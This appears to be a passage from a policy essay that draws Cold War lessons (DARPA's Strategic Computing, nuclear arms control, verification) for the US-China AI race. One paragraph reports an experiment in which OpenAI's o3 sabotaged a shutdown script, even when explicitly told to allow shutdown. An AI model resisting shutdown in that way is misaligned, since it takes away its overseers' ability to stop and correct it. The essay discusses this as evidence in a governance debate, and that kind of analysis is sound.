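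Most money for AI no longer comes from the government, though. AI accounts for only about 1% of the Pentagon's budget, according to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of her interview with the defence analyst Paul Scharre. He thinks the United States and China are competing to adopt AI rather than to outspend each other on it. Companies also like tasks with clear scores, but they are mostly trying to impress civilian customers. The prediction holds for government-funded research but fails for the field as a whole.

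### Enemies will get more attention than a system's own goals

Cold War defence agencies paid to protect bombs from thieves and computers from spies, but nobody paid for research on Wiener's problem of a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal. The agencies did protect bombs against fire, so military sponsors could take a danger seriously even when no enemy was behind it.

The prediction holds for recent American policy. The June 2026 order concentrates on cyberattacks, and Hegseth has openly accepted imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. Britain is a partial exception, because its renamed institute went on to fund alignment research.

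Some supporters of racing recognize the danger from a system's own goals. Dodge and Hochberg, in the part of their paper that Claude largely wrote, cite an experiment in which Palisade Research tested whether AI models would let a script shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and still did in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg take this as a reason to keep advanced AI from spreading, and they conclude that the United States should go as fast as possible. But export controls on China would not prevent an American model from resisting shutdown in an American laboratory.

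### Protest inside the field will change little until a programme disappoints

In 1984 Severo Ornstein and his co-authors called Strategic Computing "a combination of ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism" and exaggeration. DARPA continued the program. Its aims narrowed only after Saul Amarel took over DARPA's computing office in 1985, because he doubted that one general system could serve many purposes. For example, a vision program written for a vehicle did not work in a factory.

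Advice from an insider has sometimes worked before anything went wrong. Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons in Europe on Jerome Wiesner's recommendation, although no bomb had been stolen. But Wiesner advised the president directly, whereas Ornstein was writing in a magazine.

Events in 2026 contradict the prediction about what makes officials listen. Trump's administration apparently set up its review of new models because Mythos Preview worked so well that it alarmed officials. Protest alone still seems to have little influence, since Trump took no more than a day to reject Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, but that was less than three months ago.

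### When the rival fades or promises fail, funding will leave, and safety work with it

DARPA lost $47.5 million when Congress ordered cuts to military research at the end of 1985. Strategic Computing did not appear in any annual report or congressional testimony after 1988, and by 1990 its AI goals had disappeared. But the first cuts came from a drive to reduce the federal deficit, before anyone could say that Japan had failed, so this case is weaker than it looks.

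Salisbury and Roland also describe the programme's end differently. Salisbury calls it a collapse, although she credits the programme with speech and language systems that reached military and commercial users. Roland stresses that its managers kept their strategy, dropped machine intelligence as the goal and continued under the name "high performance computing". Some of the funding therefore continued even though the programme had not delivered the machine intelligence it promised.

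The prediction about safety has even less support, because Strategic Computing seems to have had little safety research to lose. Nuclear history points the other way. *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (von Hippel, 2026) describes the deep cuts the superpowers made in their arsenals as tensions relaxed after 1986. By contrast, *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations* (Sokov, 2025) found arms control in crisis. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces was due to expire in February 2026, and apart from two short attempts, the two countries had held no substantive talks on a new one since 2011.

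For AI the prediction is untested, since China is still a rival and the technology has not failed. Investors could end the boom even if neither changes. Ferguson considers a case in which companies invest $9 trillion over five years. A 10% return would require $900 billion in annual profit, and so about $2.7 trillion in annual revenue. If revenue fell short, companies might cut their safety teams whatever China was doing. Work that officials justify by the rivalry, such as the government's evaluation of DeepSeek, would be at more risk from better relations with Beijing.

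### How much the Cold War cases can support

Four of the five predictions rely on Strategic Computing, and the same agency was also involved in most of the other AI cases, so these cases are weak evidence for any general rule.

Looking for patterns in hindsight weakens the evidence further. If each possible pattern has an even chance of fitting any one of three episodes, it will fit all three by luck one time in eight. A historian who tries forty patterns should therefore expect about five to fit all three by luck alone. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons face the same problem. They have one main case and an incomplete record of it, and they cannot rerun history to see what a different choice would have done.

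The Pentagon has much less power over today's AI companies than ARPA had over its laboratories, so the Cold War predictions about where funding goes and when it stops apply least well today.

Machine translation, speech understanding and Strategic Computing all lost support after their results were judged disappointing. AI systems now write software and break into computers, so a similar disappointment may be a long way off. The atomic bomb worked, so it may be a better precedent in this respect than early AI.

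Another difference is that people who build AI now warn of losing control of it, a worry Arthur Samuel of IBM dismissed in 1960. Eric Schmidt, who chaired the 2021 commission on AI, later wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Aleksandr Wang that a race could push officials to accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" (quoted in Rendall et al.). Such warnings can serve a company's interests, as David Sacks suspects. Still, they have reached a president, which Wiener's article in *Science* apparently never did.

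### Opposite lessons from the nuclear arms race

Strategists draw very different lessons from the nuclear arms race, sometimes from the same event. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal, President Eisenhower offered to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Cullen O'Keefe, in a work that Hatz reviews, uses this as the model for "Chips for Peace", in which countries that regulate advanced AI would share its benefits and keep the necessary chips from countries that refuse. Dodge and Hochberg see Eisenhower's offer as a warning, because some of the shared technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes.

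They think security comes from staying ahead. They argue that Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union broke arms agreements, while American institutions kept the United States from cheating. They add that treaties limited what Americans could learn about the weapons they covered, while a country that cheated could keep learning. The danger is real, but they don't compare these treaties with what would have happened in an unlimited race. A treaty that one side partly breaks can still leave both sides safer than no treaty. They also say that Germany went unpunished because other countries lacked the political will to act, which supports enforcing agreements as much as avoiding them.

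Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its extreme secrecy. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, concludes that a leading AI project could not count on keeping its ideas secret, and so would have little time left for safety work at the end. If he is right, Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then use it for safety work would fail just when the lead was needed.

Ferguson wants the two countries to negotiate. He notes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its arsenal until it had caught up, but thinks China should talk now because it is behind and therefore open to attack. The Soviet precedent counts against his argument, because the Soviet Union was also behind in 1946, when the United States presented the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control. Moscow rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent,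 according to research by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz summarises. They add that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could badly hurt the other. China's willingness to set up a channel for AI incidents in September 2026 gives Ferguson some support, but warning a rival about an accident is a much smaller concession than accepting a limit.

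*The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), co-written by Henry Kissinger, is more hopeful. It starts from the fact that no country had used a nuclear weapon in war for more than seven decades. Restraint is part of the reason, but the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest that luck is too. Smaller agreements have been possible. In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI from deciding to launch a nuclear war. American and Chinese experts had prepared for that agreement through five years of unofficial talks, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*.

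Whether rivals can check each other's compliance is partly a political question. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each government had to make a political judgment about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

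Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this to a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare every very large AI training run in advance and let a joint body check records from the chips. The records that prove compliance could also reveal how a laboratory works and how fast a country could mobilise its computers. If a government withholds some of them for this reason, its rival becomes suspicious and asks for more, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Better monitoring software could make this worse, because it would extract more secrets from the same data. Daley thinks a limited agreement is possible, but only if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that thought it was ahead, and that its lead could bring a decisive strategic advantage, would have little reason to sign.

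An agreement between rivals may also benefit them at everyone else's expense. In *What History Can Teach* (2020), the historian James Cameron argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Ferguson openly proposes a similar system, in which the United States and China would use their control of advanced AI to keep the most dangerous models from spreading.

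*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) argues that nuclear-style controls suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment inspectors can watch. Today's largest models fit that description because they need enormous data centres. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspectors would then have much less to watch, so a treaty modelled on nuclear arms control would have to come before then.
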